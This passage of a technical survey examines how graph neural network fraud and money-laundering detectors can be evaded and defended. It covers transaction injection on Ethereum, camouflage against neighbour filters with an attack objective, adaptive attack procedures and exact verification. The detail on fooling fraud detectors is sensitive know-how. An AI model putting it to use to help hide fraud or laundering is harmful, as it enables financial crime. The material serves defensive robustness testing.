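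*TransXion* (2026), a money-laundering benchmark, includes several of these missing moves. Its generator edits realistic laundering schemes by inserting intermediaries, merging similar accounts, splitting flows among more recipients, and adjusting amounts or times. It searches for edit sequences that evade a trained monitor while keeping the accounts valid, the amounts nonnegative, and the payments in a consistent order. The resulting data therefore tests a detector on laundering schemes already modified to evade one monitor, although edits that evade that monitor may not evade the detector.

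### Ethereum attacks that use real transactions

On a public blockchain, an attacker can see the whole transaction graph and add to it for a fee. In *The Feature-Space Illusion*, Frankart, Simonetto and Cordy (2026) argue that most attack research ignores how blockchain features are computed from transactions. To raise an account's average payment, an attacker has to make and pay for valid transactions rather than edit the detector's input directly. Those transactions may change other features too. The paper's attack therefore uses a GNN's gradients to decide which transactions to create. For fraud rings, it concentrates on the accounts that are hardest to hide.

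Frankart and colleagues tested seven GNN architectures on 633,244 real Ethereum transactions among 30,231 addresses. Attacks on GATv2, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, succeeded 78.4% of the time with only two or three transactions, at negligible cost compared with the proceeds of the fraud. GraphSAGE, which combines a sample of each node's neighbours, withstood 85.2% of attacks and detected fraud well, with an F1 score of 0.905.

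Frankart and colleagues suggest that GraphSAGE's decisions are more stable than GATv2's because it uses sampling rather than learned attention. Choi and colleagues' attack on review and insurance graphs gives some support for the weakness of attention, since it also severely damaged GAT, an earlier attention-based model. But GraphSAGE and GATv2 differ in more than sampling, so isolating its effect would require training the same model with and without it.

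Adversarial training improved robustness by up to 53.6% in architectures that learn how to combine neighbours, but made sampling-based models worse. Multi-GIN, which Heijmans and colleagues also trained on sampled neighbourhoods, still benefited, so sampling alone does not prevent adversarial training from helping. A bank should test the defence on its own architecture before relying on it. Attacks also transferred poorly between architectures, which led Frankart and colleagues to suggest combining several detectors. An attacker who knows about the combination could still search for transactions that fool all of them.

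*Feature-Context Consistency* uses another Ethereum graph, with about 153,000 accounts, to test a detector that needs no fraud labels. The detector checks whether a new account's features fit the average features of its neighbours. The attacker adds an account and controls its features and links, but not the features of existing accounts. In one attack, the fraud account links to 50 decoys that resemble legitimate accounts. In another, it links to the ten legitimate accounts with the most connections.

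Two other attacks in the study replace the neighbours' average with random noise, which may not correspond to any actual set of transactions. This is the problem that Frankart and colleagues describe. The detector's AUC of at least 0.96 is therefore more informative for the attacks that use decoys and well-connected accounts. Its threshold allows about 5% of legitimate accounts to trigger an alert, which could mean more than 7,000 false alarms on a graph of this size.

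| | Heijmans and colleagues | Frankart and colleagues | *Feature-Context Consistency* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Simulated bank payments | Real Ethereum transactions | Real Ethereum phishing graph with simulated attackers |
| Target | Illicit payments | Fraudulent addresses | Newly added fraud accounts |
| Permitted changes | Redirect illicit payments among criminal accounts | Create and pay for valid transactions | Choose a new account's features and links |
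| Guidance for the attacker | Full knowledge of the detector and labels | Gradients from a GNN | Fixed strategies, without the detector's gradients |
| Main result | PR-AUC falls by up to a fifth for Multi-GIN | 78.4% success against GATv2, 14.8% against GraphSAGE | AUC of at least 0.96 under four attacks |

The first two columns show that two or three new transactions can hide an Ethereum address, while redirecting dozens of existing payments barely changes a bank detector's overall score. These results measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the detectors by robustness. One plausible reason for the contrast is that new transactions can dilute suspicious evidence with legitimate neighbours, whereas the IBM attacker can only move money among criminals. Testing both types of change on the same graph would show whether this explains the difference.

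*Evaluating the Vulnerability of ML-Based Ethereum* (Alghuried, Alkinoon and colleagues, 2025) found that phishing detectors that classify Ethereum transactions by their own features, without a graph, were also prone to simple attacks. The damage varied between algorithms, and both adversarial training and better feature selection helped.

### When random links improve the detector

The real links in the Elliptic Bitcoin graph may already harm a detector, so attacks on the graph need an additional check. In *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, Maganti (2026) trained GraphSAGE on Elliptic and got F1 scores of 0.290 with the real links, 0.380 with randomly shuffled links and 0.316 with no links. Maganti argues that fraudulent transactions have mostly legitimate neighbours, so combining their features makes fraud look legitimate. An attacker who links fraudulent transactions to legitimate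 ones relies on the same effect.

However, these scores come from a weak version of the model. In a separate experiment, GraphSAGE scored 0.294 when it had access to the test period's links during training, but 0.689 when Maganti withheld them. The shuffling test's score of 0.290 with real links is close to the lower score, so random links might not also improve the stronger version. That version still scored below a random forest trained on the transaction features, which scored 0.821.

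An attack test on Elliptic should therefore use the strongest version of the detector and include both controls, shuffled links and no links. It should also report each time step separately, because the fraud rate among labelled transactions falls from 11.6% in the training period to 0.3% late in the test period. One step has only three fraudulent transactions, so hiding one of them would lower recall by a third if the detector had caught all three.

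## Making a detector harder to fool

Besides adversarial training, some defences work on the graph itself. They discard misleading neighbours, learn corrected links or flag newly injected nodes. None has been proven to withstand every attack within a given budget, so the evidence for each depends on how strong an attack its developers tried. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN, the two best-known neighbour filters, were not tested against any attack by their developers.

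### Filtering camouflaged neighbours

Dou and colleagues designed CARE-GNN to counter two kinds of camouflage. In feature camouflage, fraudsters alter their content, for instance by adding special characters to a fake review so that a text filter misses it. In relation camouflage, they connect to many benign accounts.

For each node and each type of link, CARE-GNN does the following:

1. A one-layer classifier scores the node and its neighbours from their own features. The distance between nodes $v$ and $u$ is the difference between their scores, $D(v,u) = |\tanh(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}_v + b) - \tanh(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}_u + b)|$.
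2. The filter ranks the neighbours by distance and keeps the closest share $p$.
3. The GNN averages the neighbours it kept, multiplies the average by $p$, and adds the results for all link types to the node's own vector.

The share $p$ starts at 0.5 for every link type. After each pass through the training data, it rises by 0.02 if the average distance to the selected neighbours has fallen or stayed the same, and drops by 0.02 if the distance has grown. Dou and colleagues set these shares using only fraud nodes, because missing a fraudster is worse than raising a false alarm.

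CARE-GNN reached an AUC of 0.757 on YelpChi and 0.897 on Amazon. GraphConsis, an earlier detector that filters neighbours without using labels, reached 0.621 and 0.855. These results measure performance on the disguises already present in the data, some of which come from how the graphs link reviews and users.

*Pick and Choose* (Liu, Ao and colleagues, 2021) combines a similar filter with a remedy for class imbalance. Its detector, PC-GNN, is more likely to pick training nodes from rarer classes, so it trains on a balanced sample. It then drops the half of each node's neighbours whose predicted labels differ most from the node's own. For fraud nodes, it also adds links to similar fraud nodes elsewhere in the graph, since fraudsters may avoid dealing with one another. These links require a known label, so a new, unlabelled fraud node cannot get them.

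Liu, Ao and colleagues removed each component in turn. The table gives the AUC on the two review graphs and on M7 and M9, two graphs of Alibaba credit users with more than 100 non-defaulters for every defaulter.

| Detector | YelpChi | Amazon | M7 | M9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 0.762 | 0.907 | 0.784 | 0.758 |
| PC-GNN without balanced sampling | 0.784 | 0.947 | 0.743 | 0.658 |
| PC-GNN without neighbour selection | 0.785 | 0.953 | 0.813 | 0.767 |
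| Full PC-GNN | 0.799 | 0.959 | 0.819 | 0.785 |

Neighbour selection adds at most 0.018, while balanced sampling adds 0.076 on M7 and 0.127 on M9. Where fraud is rare, most of PC-GNN's advantage therefore comes from handling imbalance. Selection matters more at a fixed decision threshold, where it raised the geometric mean of the two classes' detection rates on M7 from 0.44 to 0.66.

Later detectors moved away from only discarding neighbours. According to *Autonomous Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Graph-Based Fraud Detection* (2026), H2-FDetector (2022) also uses links between unlike nodes, and ConsisGAD (2024) trains for consistent predictions when a neighbourhood changes. Song and colleagues argue that adjusting local neighbourhoods can help fraudsters hide, because benign nodes are so numerous that the adjustment magnifies the existing bias.

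### An attacker who knows the filter

In the earlier example, a fraud node had four neighbours with a suspicion score of 0.9 and added five that scored 0.1, which lowered the mean to 0.46. Suppose a filter keeps only the four neighbours whose scores are closest to the node's own. If the node also scores 0.9, the filter keeps the original four, the mean returns to 0.9 and the attack fails.

Suppose the fraudster also edits their own features until their score is 0.2. The innocuous neighbours are now the closest, so the filter keeps four of those and discards all the suspicious ones. The mean drops to 0.1, which is lower than without a filter. Feature camouflage and relation camouflage reinforce each other because the filter uses the fraudster's own features to choose which neighbours to keep.

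The attacker may not need to change the target. CARE-GNN's filter reduces a YelpChi review's 32 features to one weighted sum, so many different reviews get the same score. An attacker who knows the weights can raise one feature and lower another so that an injected review still passes the filter. Of the reviews that pass, the attacker can then choose the one that pushes the GNN furthest towards "benign". Keeping features within realistic ranges leaves the attacker fewer reviews to choose from, but doesn't remove the choice.

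No published test of either filter appears to include these attacks, but the existing evidence is discouraging. MonTi, the gang attack of Choi and colleagues, hid most of the YelpChi fraud that PC-GNN had caught, without using any information about PC-GNN's filter. Both detectors also average the neighbours they keep, and mean aggregation was the more vulnerable type in the verification experiments of Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska. Gains against observed camouflage are therefore poor evidence that a detector would withstand a deliberate attack.

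### Learning a cleaner graph

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Fraud Detection from Attacks*, object that filters throw away useful detail. Their model, GLSGNN, learns a new weight for every link while it learns to classify nodes. It starts with a singular value decomposition, which writes the adjacency matrix as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength:

$$\mathbf{A} = \mathbf{U}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\mathbf{V}^\top = \sum_{i} \sigma_i\,\mathbf{u}_i\mathbf{v}_i^\top$$

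Some earlier defences keep only the strongest patterns, on the theory that an attack mostly affects the weak ones. GLSGNN keeps them all and adjusts the three matrices during training. It multiplies them back together, sets negative link weights to zero and passes the resulting graph $\hat{\mathbf{A}}$ to a two-layer GAT. The training loss has four parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \alpha\,\|\hat{\mathbf{A}}\|_F + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{i,j}\hat{A}_{ij}(y_i - y_j)^2 + \gamma\,\|\hat{\mathbf{A}} - \mathbf{A}\|_F$$

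$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ is the classification error, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The second term penalises large link weights, because attackers tend to add links. The third penalises links between fraudulent and benign nodes, and the fourth keeps the learned graph close to the input graph.

The third term suits fraud graphs badly. Only about 5% of a fraud node's neighbours in the merged Amazon graph are fraudulent, so the term penalises most of that node's genuine links along with any fake ones. It also sums over every pair of nodes, so a reimplementation should include only training nodes to keep the test labels from shaping the learned graph. The size of $\hat{\mathbf{A}}$ is a further obstacle, since it has 143 million entries for Amazon and would have 2.1 billion for YelpChi.

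Wu and colleagues tested GLSGNN against a poisoning attack on the Amazon graph and on a graph of 13,643 medical insurance claims, 38% of them fraudulent. For the insurance data, they selected a share of the fraud nodes and replaced features such as reimbursements with values from the middle fifth of the range for normal claims. They then changed each selected claim's provider to that of a random normal claim, which linked it to normal nodes. On Amazon, they could not tell which features a fraudster controls, so they altered random ones. They also added fake links directly. The table gives the AUC for each share of altered fraud nodes.

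| Graph and model | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, GLSGNN | 0.967 | 0.974 | 0.968 | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.965 |
| Amazon, RT-GCN | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.957 | 0.968 | 0.963 | 0.966 |
| Amazon, ProGNN | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.791 |
| Amazon, GAT | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.886 | 0.910 | 0.889 | 0.883 |
| Amazon, GCN | 0.830 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
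| Insurance, GLSGNN | 0.730 | 0.725 | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.736 | 0.733 |
| Insurance, GAT | 0.688 | 0.711 | 0.682 | 0.687 | 0.685 | 0.686 |
| Insurance, GCN | 0.694 | 0.643 | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.640 | 0.646 |

GLSGNN's scores barely change under the attack, and its F1 stays within about 0.01 on Amazon and 0.005 on the insurance data. But GCN, which has no defence, loses only 0.006 AUC on Amazon. If the attack had made a quarter of the fraud nodes indistinguishable from benign ones, GCN's AUC would have fallen to about 0.75. The attack changes nodes at random instead of searching for harmful changes, and an Amazon user has 737 neighbours on average, so a few fake links hardly alter the mean over those neighbours.

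The insurance results are noisier. GLSGNN gets its highest score when the attack alters 15% of the fraud nodes, and GCN does better at 10% than at 5%, so variation between runs may be larger than the effect of the attack. The best evidence for the defence is that GLSGNN lost 0.003 on Amazon, while GAT, the model inside it, lost 0.033. The results show that GLSGNN detects insurance fraud better than the other models tested, with or without the attack, but they don't show how well it would do against a competent attacker.

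### Spotting injected nodes

A platform can also leave its detector unchanged and look for the nodes an attacker has added. In *Feature-Context Consistency*, Bayram and Cordy reason that an established account comes to resemble the accounts it deals with, whereas a newly injected one has no such history. Their method learns from a pool of nodes that the platform assumes are legitimate.

It first averages the features of a node's neighbours to form the node's context $\mathbf{c}$. If neighbours usually differ on some feature, the method flips that feature's sign. A restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple neural network that learns which inputs are typical, then measures how much the context adds to the plausibility of the node's features $\mathbf{v}$:

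$$\mathrm{CB}(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{c}) = \sum_j \left[\,s(\mathbf{w}_j^\top\mathbf{v} + \hat{c}_j + b_j) - s(\mathbf{w}_j^\top\mathbf{v} + b_j)\,\right], \qquad s(x) = \log(1+e^x)$$

Each $j$ is one hidden unit of the network, and $\hat{c}_j$ is the signal that the unit receives from the context. If the features contribute 1, the unit adds about 1.74 to the score when the context contributes 2, but only 0.07 when the context contributes 0.1. The method flags nodes that score below a threshold, which is set so that 5% of legitimate nodes fall below it. In the Ethereum graph, a typical legitimate account scored 1,046 and an injected one scored 28.

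The table gives the AUC (%) for four simulated attacks on Ethereum accounts, Reddit users, crowdsourcing workers (Tolokers) and YelpChi reviews connected only by R-T-R links.

| Injected node | Ethereum | Reddit | Tolokers | YelpChi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud features, random context | 99.9 | 99.4 | 96.4 | 76.6 |
| Legitimate features, random context | 99.9 | 99.6 | 97.5 | 78.9 |
| Fraud features, links to 50 decoys | Above 99 | 100 | 98.9 | 74.9 |
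| Fraud features, links to the ten best-connected legitimate nodes | 97.6 | 97.3 | 97.2 | 98.2 |

At the 5% threshold, the method caught 15% to 42% of the injected YelpChi reviews in the first three attacks. GraphSAGE, trained with fraud labels, caught 63% to 94%.

Bayram and Cordy attribute the weak YelpChi results to coordinated review rings. If a ring reviews a business several times in one month, R-T-R links put those reviews in one another's context. Fraudulent reviews matched their context slightly better than legitimate ones, averaging 0.306 compared with 0.293 on a scale where 1 means that features and context align perfectly.

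However, only about 5% of a fraudulent review's R-T-R neighbours are fraudulent, so the rest of the ring can rarely dominate the average. A simpler explanation is that R-T-R links reviews of the same restaurant posted in the same month, which gives a fake review almost the same neighbours as an honest one. The fake review therefore gets a plausible context automatically, even without any history.

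Neither explanation accounts for the first two attacks, which replace the context with random noise. Weak alignment among legitimate nodes can't be the whole cause either, because alignment was only 0.215 on Tolokers, where the method worked well. The fourth attack is unrealistic on YelpChi because a review cannot choose ten popular reviews as R-T-R neighbours, so its AUC of 98.2% gives a review platform little reassurance.

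Under certain assumptions, Bayram and Cordy prove that legitimate nodes score higher on average than injected ones if the injected nodes' context differs enough from a legitimate one. The proof does not cover attackers who obtain a genuine context, and on Ethereum the method missed almost all nodes with fraud features and a legitimate context. Blending the attacker's context with a typical legitimate one reduced the detection rate to below 50% once the legitimate part exceeded 56%. Attackers with access to the model's weights did more damage on Reddit, where the largest changes reduced the AUC to 0.07. Fraud in the supposedly legitimate pool can also weaken the method. With 10% fraud in that pool, it caught 39% of the Ethereum accounts that linked to well-connected nodes, down from 80.5%.

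### When the attack adapts to the defence

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, surveyed 49 defences and found that almost none had been tested against one. Their developers had usually attacked an undefended GCN and then run the defended model on the resulting graph. Before running any experiments, Mujkanovic and colleagues chose seven popular defences that covered the main approaches. They then designed adaptive attacks for each.

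On two citation graphs, the adaptive attacks reduced measured robustness by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences were less robust than an undefended GCN, and most of the others were about equally robust. SVD-GCN, which keeps only the strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix, did worst. Its accuracy on one graph fell below 24% when the attacker changed links equal to 2% of the total.

Several of the seven resemble the fraud defences, though none was a fraud detector. Jaccard-GCN and GNNGuard filter neighbours by feature similarity, much as CARE-GNN and PC-GNN filter them by predicted label. ProGNN learns a sparse, low-rank graph under several penalties, much like GLSGNN. ProGNN's AUC stayed at 0.791 throughout Wu and colleagues' Amazon test, but Mujkanovic and colleagues successfully attacked it on the citation graphs. An unchanged AUC in Wu and colleagues' test is therefore weak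 evidence of robustness, for GLSGNN as well.

*GPromptShield* (2026) attributes such failures to defences that rely on one hand-picked property of malicious links, such as joining dissimilar nodes. The attacker can search only for links without that property. One proposed alternative uses examples produced by attacks to train a detector to recognise unusual links, although its success may depend on which attacks produced them.

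Running a standard attack directly on the defended model may not be enough to test a defence. Ngo and colleagues did this with PR-BCD, and the results differed only marginally from those of attacking through a surrogate. They did not study attacks designed around each defence's mechanism, so their low error rates for GNNGuard do not contradict Mujkanovic and colleagues, who found that deleting links was especially effective against GNNGuard.

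Even a test described as adaptive may give the attacker powers that do not match a fraudster's. *RGDM* (2026) presents a defence that generates synthetic graph structure before training a GNN. In its adaptive test, the attacker changes the final graph after the generation step, and the defence still gives a statistically significant improvement. But a fraudster can change only the records that enter the platform's system, so a more relevant attack would alter those records to mislead the generator. *RGDM* cautions that the gains apply to the tested attacks at one budget and are not a certificate of robustness.

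### Running an adaptive test

The following procedure adapts the six steps of Mujkanovic and colleagues to a fraud detector:

1. Identify what the defence changes and which of its inputs the attacker controls. For CARE-GNN, these include the target's own features, which influence the choice of neighbours.
2. Try cheap attacks first. Reuse altered graphs that fooled other detectors, and run a greedy search that tests every permitted action and keeps the most harmful one.
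3. Run a gradient-based attack through the whole defended detector. If a step blocks the gradients, replace it with a smooth version or switch it off during the search.
4. Add the defence's own rule to the attacker's objective, so that the search favours changes that pass it.
5. Use an objective that doesn't waste the budget on fraud nodes the detector already misses. Tune the number of search steps and the step size, and restart from several points.
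6. Restore the complete defence and run it on the altered graph. For a poisoning attack, retrain the detector first, with several random seeds.
7. At each budget, report the worst result from any of the attacks.

For a neighbour filter, the attacker's objective in step 4 could be

$$\min\;\left(s_t^{\text{fraud}} - s_t^{\text{benign}}\right) + \lambda\sum_{u \in I}\max\left(D(t,u) - r_t,\,0\right)$$

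where $t$ is the target, $I$ is the set of injected neighbours and $r_t$ is the largest distance at which the filter still keeps a neighbour. The second part is zero once every injected neighbour passes the filter, and $\lambda$ sets its importance. The search needs to recompute $r_t$ as it adds neighbours, because the filter keeps a share of them instead of a fixed number.

The problem in step 3 arises because the filter has a hard cut-off, so a discarded neighbour has no effect on the output and provides no gradient. During the search, the tester can instead give each neighbour a weight that falls gradually from 1 to 0 around $r_t$. Discarded neighbours then provide a gradient too, which the attacker can use to find the feature changes that would get them accepted.

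Developing an adaptive attack need not take long. Mujkanovic and colleagues had a first working attack on Jaccard-GCN in about half an hour and one on SVD-GCN in three days. They also published their altered graphs as a quick first test for new defences, but warned that passing it does not replace testing against an adaptive attack. A similar collection for YelpChi or the IBM payments would have to follow the rules by which reviews and payments create links.

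### Signs of a false gain

A fair test compares the defended GNN with a features-only model and with an undefended GNN tuned the same way. Mujkanovic and colleagues count a defence's accuracy only while it stays above that of the features-only model, because below that point it is better to discard the graph. On the Amazon dataset, many GNNs would fall below the features-only model even without an attack.

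| Warning sign | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The attack hardly harms the undefended model | The attack is too weak | Strengthen it until the undefended model fails |
| A larger budget does less damage | A failed search or noisy results | Include the best attack from each smaller budget, and repeat the runs |
| An attack borrowed from another model beats the direct one | The defence blocks the gradients | Use a smooth version of the defence during the search |
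| A poisoning attack works with only one random seed | The search has fitted one trained model | Search against several models |
| The defended model catches more attacked fraud but also flags more honest users | A shifted threshold | Compare both models at the same false-alarm rate |

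## Exact verification on Amazon and Yelp

Even a well-designed adaptive attack can miss a change that would make a detector fail. Given enough time, exact verification of a single prediction either proves that no allowed change alters it or finds one that does. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025) built an exact verifier called GNNev and ran it on the Amazon and Yelp graphs.

There are usually too many allowed graphs to check one by one. Lu and colleagues proved that the verification problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They did this by turning the subset sum problem into an attack on a small GNN. Suppose a node's four neighbours have the values 3, 5, 6 and −8, the attacker may delete up to three links, and the prediction changes only if the remaining values add up to zero. Deleting the link to the 6 works here, but with hundreds of neighbours the right combination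 can be very hard to find.

### Turning an attack into constraints

GNNev encodes all the allowed graphs as one set of constraints and passes it to Gurobi, a commercial solver. Any solution is a successful attack, and if none exists, the prediction is robust. For a GNN with $K$ layers, only nodes within $K$ links of the target can affect its prediction, so the constraints leave out the rest of the graph.

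In simplified form, the constraints cover four things:

1. Links. A variable $a_{uv}$ is 1 if the altered graph has a link from $u$ to $v$ and 0 if it does not. Links outside the fragile set keep their original value.
2. Budgets. Each deleted link contributes $1 - a_{uv}$ and each added link contributes $a_{uv}$. These sums must stay within the global and local budgets, and features within their permitted ranges.
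3. Layers. Each node's vector must follow from the previous layer's vectors, as in the GNN's own formula.
4. Objective. Some other class must score at least as high as the original one. For a node that the detector flags, this means $s^{\text{benign}} \ge s^{\text{fraud}}$, so GNNev counts a tie as a successful attack.

The layers are the difficult part because a neighbour's message counts only if the link exists. The message is the product $m = a\,h$, where both the link $a$ and the neighbour's value $h$ are unknown, and solvers of this kind work best with linear constraints. If $h$ is known to lie between $L$ and $U$, four linear inequalities can replace the product:

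$$L\,a \le m \le U\,a, \qquad h - U(1-a) \le m \le h - L(1-a)$$

The first pair forces $m = 0$ when $a = 0$, and the second pair forces $m = h$ when $a = 1$. Sum aggregation then adds the messages. Mean aggregation also divides by the number of neighbours, which depends on the same link variables. Maximum aggregation has to select the largest value among the links that exist.

The inequalities are exact when $a$ is 0 or 1, but the solver saves time by first letting $a$ take fractional values. With fractional values, a wider range from $L$ to $U$ admits more impossible solutions, which the solver takes longer to rule out. The problem can also be large. For an Amazon user with 200 nodes in its three-hop neighbourhood, Liu and colleagues' formulas have up to 40,000 link variables and about 18 million real-valued ones.

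### Bounds for an uncertain neighbourhood

GNNev narrows the ranges before it calls the solver. It starts with the known range of each input feature and works forward through the layers, computing lower and upper bounds on the aggregated value at each node.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the calculation with five neighbours, here called A to E, and a budget of one change:

| Neighbour | Link | Lowest value | Highest value |
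|---|---|---|---|
| A | Exists, cannot change | 0 | 1 |
| B | Exists, can be deleted | 2 | 3 |
| C | Exists, can be deleted | 3 | 5 |
| D | Missing, can be added | −3 | 4 |
| E | Missing, can be added | −2 | 2 |

The attacker has five options, including doing nothing. For each one, the lowest result comes from giving every remaining neighbour its lowest value, and the highest result from giving each its highest value:

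| Change | Lowest maximum | Highest maximum | Lowest mean | Highest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 1.67 | 3 |
| Delete B | 3 | 5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Delete C | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Add D | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 3.25 |
| Add E | 3 | 5 | 0.75 | 2.75 |

The maximum therefore lies between 2 and 5. Deleting C gives the lower bound, because B is then the largest neighbour and could be as low as 2. The upper bound requires no change. The mean lies between 0.5 and 3.25. Adding D gives both bounds, since (0 + 2 + 3 − 3) / 4 = 0.5 and (1 + 3 + 5 + 4) / 4 = 3.25.

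A plain calculation that ignores the budget gives −3 to 5 for the maximum and −1.67 to 3.33 for the mean. Its lower bound for the mean, (0 − 3 − 2) / 3, would require the attacker to make four changes, deleting B and C and adding D and E. The maximum cannot reach −3 under any budget, since A always stays and is never below 0. If the detector flagged this node whenever the mean exceeded 0.4, the tighter bounds would immediately prove the prediction robust, but the plain ones would not.

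GNNev does not list every option, because real neighbourhoods have too many. For the mean, it considers each way of splitting the budget $s$ between $s_2$ deletions and $s_3$ additions. Let $X_1$ hold the fixed neighbours, $X_2$ the removable ones and $X_3$ the ones that the attacker can add. The upper bound for one split is

$$\frac{\sum_{x \in X_1} \overline{x} \;+\; \text{the } |X_2| - s_2 \text{ largest } \overline{x} \text{ in } X_2 \;+\; \text{the } s_3 \text{ largest } \overline{x} \text{ in } X_3}{|X_1| + |X_2| - s_2 + s_3}$$

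where $\overline{x}$ is a neighbour's highest value and the two phrases stand for sums of the values they describe. The lower bound uses the smallest lowest values instead. GNNev then takes the most extreme result over all splits, of which there are at most $(s+1)^2$.

Liu and colleagues prove that their bounds for maximum and mean are tight, meaning that some allowed change reaches them. For sums, they use a formula from *Verifying Message-Passing Neural Networks via Topology-Based Bounds Tightening* (Hojny, 2024), which can give looser bounds. In the example, it gives a lower bound of 0, although no single change can bring the sum below 2. The bound is too low because the formula counts C at its lowest value, 3, and then subtracts it at its highest, 5. This mismatch cannot occur in the first layer if the features are fixed, but it can in later layers, where the neighbours' values are uncertain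 too.

The uncertainty grows from layer to layer. The table shows the average distance between the lower and upper bounds in the last of three layers when the attacker can delete one link.

| Aggregation | Amazon, plain | Amazon, tightened | Yelp, plain | Yelp, tightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2,678 | 2,009 | 7,880 | 712 |
| Maximum | 611 | 526 | 192 | 111 |
| Mean | 467 | 227 | 34.6 | 12.5 |

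Sum has the widest ranges, which Liu and colleagues say is why it is slower to verify on the fraud graphs. Amazon's ranges may be wide partly because its features are on different scales, whereas Yelp's features all lie between 0 and 1. Narrow ranges make a model easier to verify but not necessarily more robust, since the two classes' scores may also be closer together.

Even tight bounds for each feature do not settle every case, because each bound is computed separately. The lowest suspicion score might require deleting one neighbour and the highest legitimacy score deleting another, when the budget allows only one deletion. The solver therefore has to check whether a single set of changes can produce both scores.

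### Starting from the last layer

Once GNNev has the bounds, it solves the problem in stages, beginning with the layer that produces the prediction. For a three-layer GNN, the stages are:

1. Include only the objective and the third layer. The target's neighbours may have any vectors within their bounds, even combinations that no real graph would produce.
2. If the constraints have no solution, stop and report that the prediction is robust. If they have one, it may depend on impossible vectors, so add the constraints for the second layer and solve again.
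3. If a solution still exists, add the first layer. All the vectors now have to follow from a real altered graph, so any remaining solution is an attack.

This order is safe because every real attack satisfies the constraints at every stage. It can save a lot of work, since the first stage involves only the target's direct neighbours, while the last involves everything within three links of the target. Gurobi also reuses some results from one stage in the next.

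Solving in stages reduced the average time by 4% to 24% on two citation graphs, Cora and CiteSeer, depending on the graph and aggregation rule. Robust nodes benefited most, because GNNev has to go through every stage for vulnerable nodes but can finish early for robust ones.

### The fraud experiments

Liu and colleagues used one type of link from each fraud graph, U-P-U (same product) on Amazon and R-U-R (same user) on Yelp. They trained three-layer GraphSAGE models with 32 values per node in each hidden layer and sum, maximum or mean aggregation.

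Because fraud is the smaller class, the training data was balanced, with 350 users per class on Amazon and 2,000 reviews per class on Yelp. The mean-aggregated model then reached a test accuracy of 97.6% on Amazon and 80.5% on Yelp. Labelling every Yelp test review legitimate would have been about 89.6% accurate. The model must therefore have flagged at least 3,700 legitimate Yelp reviews as fraud, even if it missed every fraudulent one.

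The verification sample contained 1,000 nodes from each graph, all of which the model had classified correctly and which had between 2 and 200 nodes in their three-hop neighbourhoods. Each class supplied 500 nodes where possible. If a class had fewer than 500 suitable nodes, all of them were included and the other class supplied the rest. Fraud is therefore far more common in the samples than in the graphs, so the overall rates need reweighting to describe a platform.

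Each task had 300 seconds on one processor core. The researchers ran three kinds of test:

- Deletion: the attacker could remove any existing link, up to the global budget.
- Addition: the attacker could add links from a list containing one randomly chosen missing link into each node.
- Feature changes: the attacker could change one feature, usually anywhere between its lowest and highest values in the data, but no links.

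GNNev solved most of the deletion tasks within the time limit. It slowed down for maximum aggregation once the budget exceeded five, and for sum aggregation on both fraud graphs. It completed every addition and feature task on Amazon and Yelp. A timeout doesn't establish whether a model is robust or vulnerable, so a tester should report timeouts separately instead of leaving them out of the total.

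### Which predictions broke

Most of the nodes that lost their robustness did so at a budget of three or less. So if altering links can change a prediction, altering a few is usually enough, at least for the small neighbourhoods in these samples. Raising the budget further mainly makes verification harder.

On Amazon, mean aggregation was weak under both deletions and additions. One plausible reason is that deleting any neighbour can shift a mean, while it affects a maximum only if that neighbour had the largest value. The difference could also come from the particular models, and training each type several times with different random seeds would help test this.

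The models were also sensitive to individual features. Changing the most damaging feature flipped 75.8% of the tasks. On Yelp, 13 of the 32 features could each flip half of the tested reviews when the model used mean aggregation. These figures are closer to a worst case than to what a fraudster could do, because a feature could take any value between the lowest and highest in the data. A new reviewer, for example, cannot easily acquire the review count of the site's most active user.

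The username attack, which flipped 29.1% of the Amazon tasks, is more realistic. The simplest remedy is to remove username length from the features and check whether detection gets worse. A tester who wants to measure what one fraudster can do should also let username length vary only at the target, because otherwise an attack may depend on changing other people's usernames. GNNev allows this, since its constraints can give every node in the neighbourhood its own range.

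### Nodes and links outside the tests

The limit of 200 nodes mostly affects Amazon. Users there have 29 U-P-U neighbours on average, so a three-hop neighbourhood can easily exceed the limit, and the sample over-represents people who reviewed obscure products. Hubs, the users with very many links, are absent. A new link changes the average over a hub's neighbours less, so a mean-aggregated model may be more robust on hubs than on the nodes tested. But a hub also gives the attacker more links to delete and more neighbours whose own links can change.

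On Yelp, the lower limit matters more. A review's R-U-R neighbourhood contains only the same user's other reviews, and few users have written more than 200. The lower limit excludes the 82% of fraudulent reviews that Dongmo and Ninyim found to have no R-U-R neighbour. These reviews are trivially safe from deletion but may be the most exposed to additions.

The single sampled link made the addition test much weaker than a real attack. If 100 of an Amazon user's roughly 11,900 possible new neighbours would hide a given fraudster, the sampled link would be one of those 100 less than 1% of the time. Raising the budget barely helps, because the target can still gain only one direct neighbour and any further additions must go to other nodes nearby. A fraudster can choose the best neighbours and add several at once.

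The vulnerabilities that GNNev found when links were added are a serious warning, because if a randomly chosen link changes a prediction, many others probably would too.

GNNev accepts larger sets of fragile edges but runs more slowly. With a budget of one link, a tester can instead try every possible link. This takes 11,900 runs of the detector for direct additions to an Amazon user, and about 2.4 million for additions anywhere in a neighbourhood of 200 nodes, which is still feasible for a small model. With two new links to the target, there are about 71 million combinations, and a verifier that can rule out many of them at once becomes useful.

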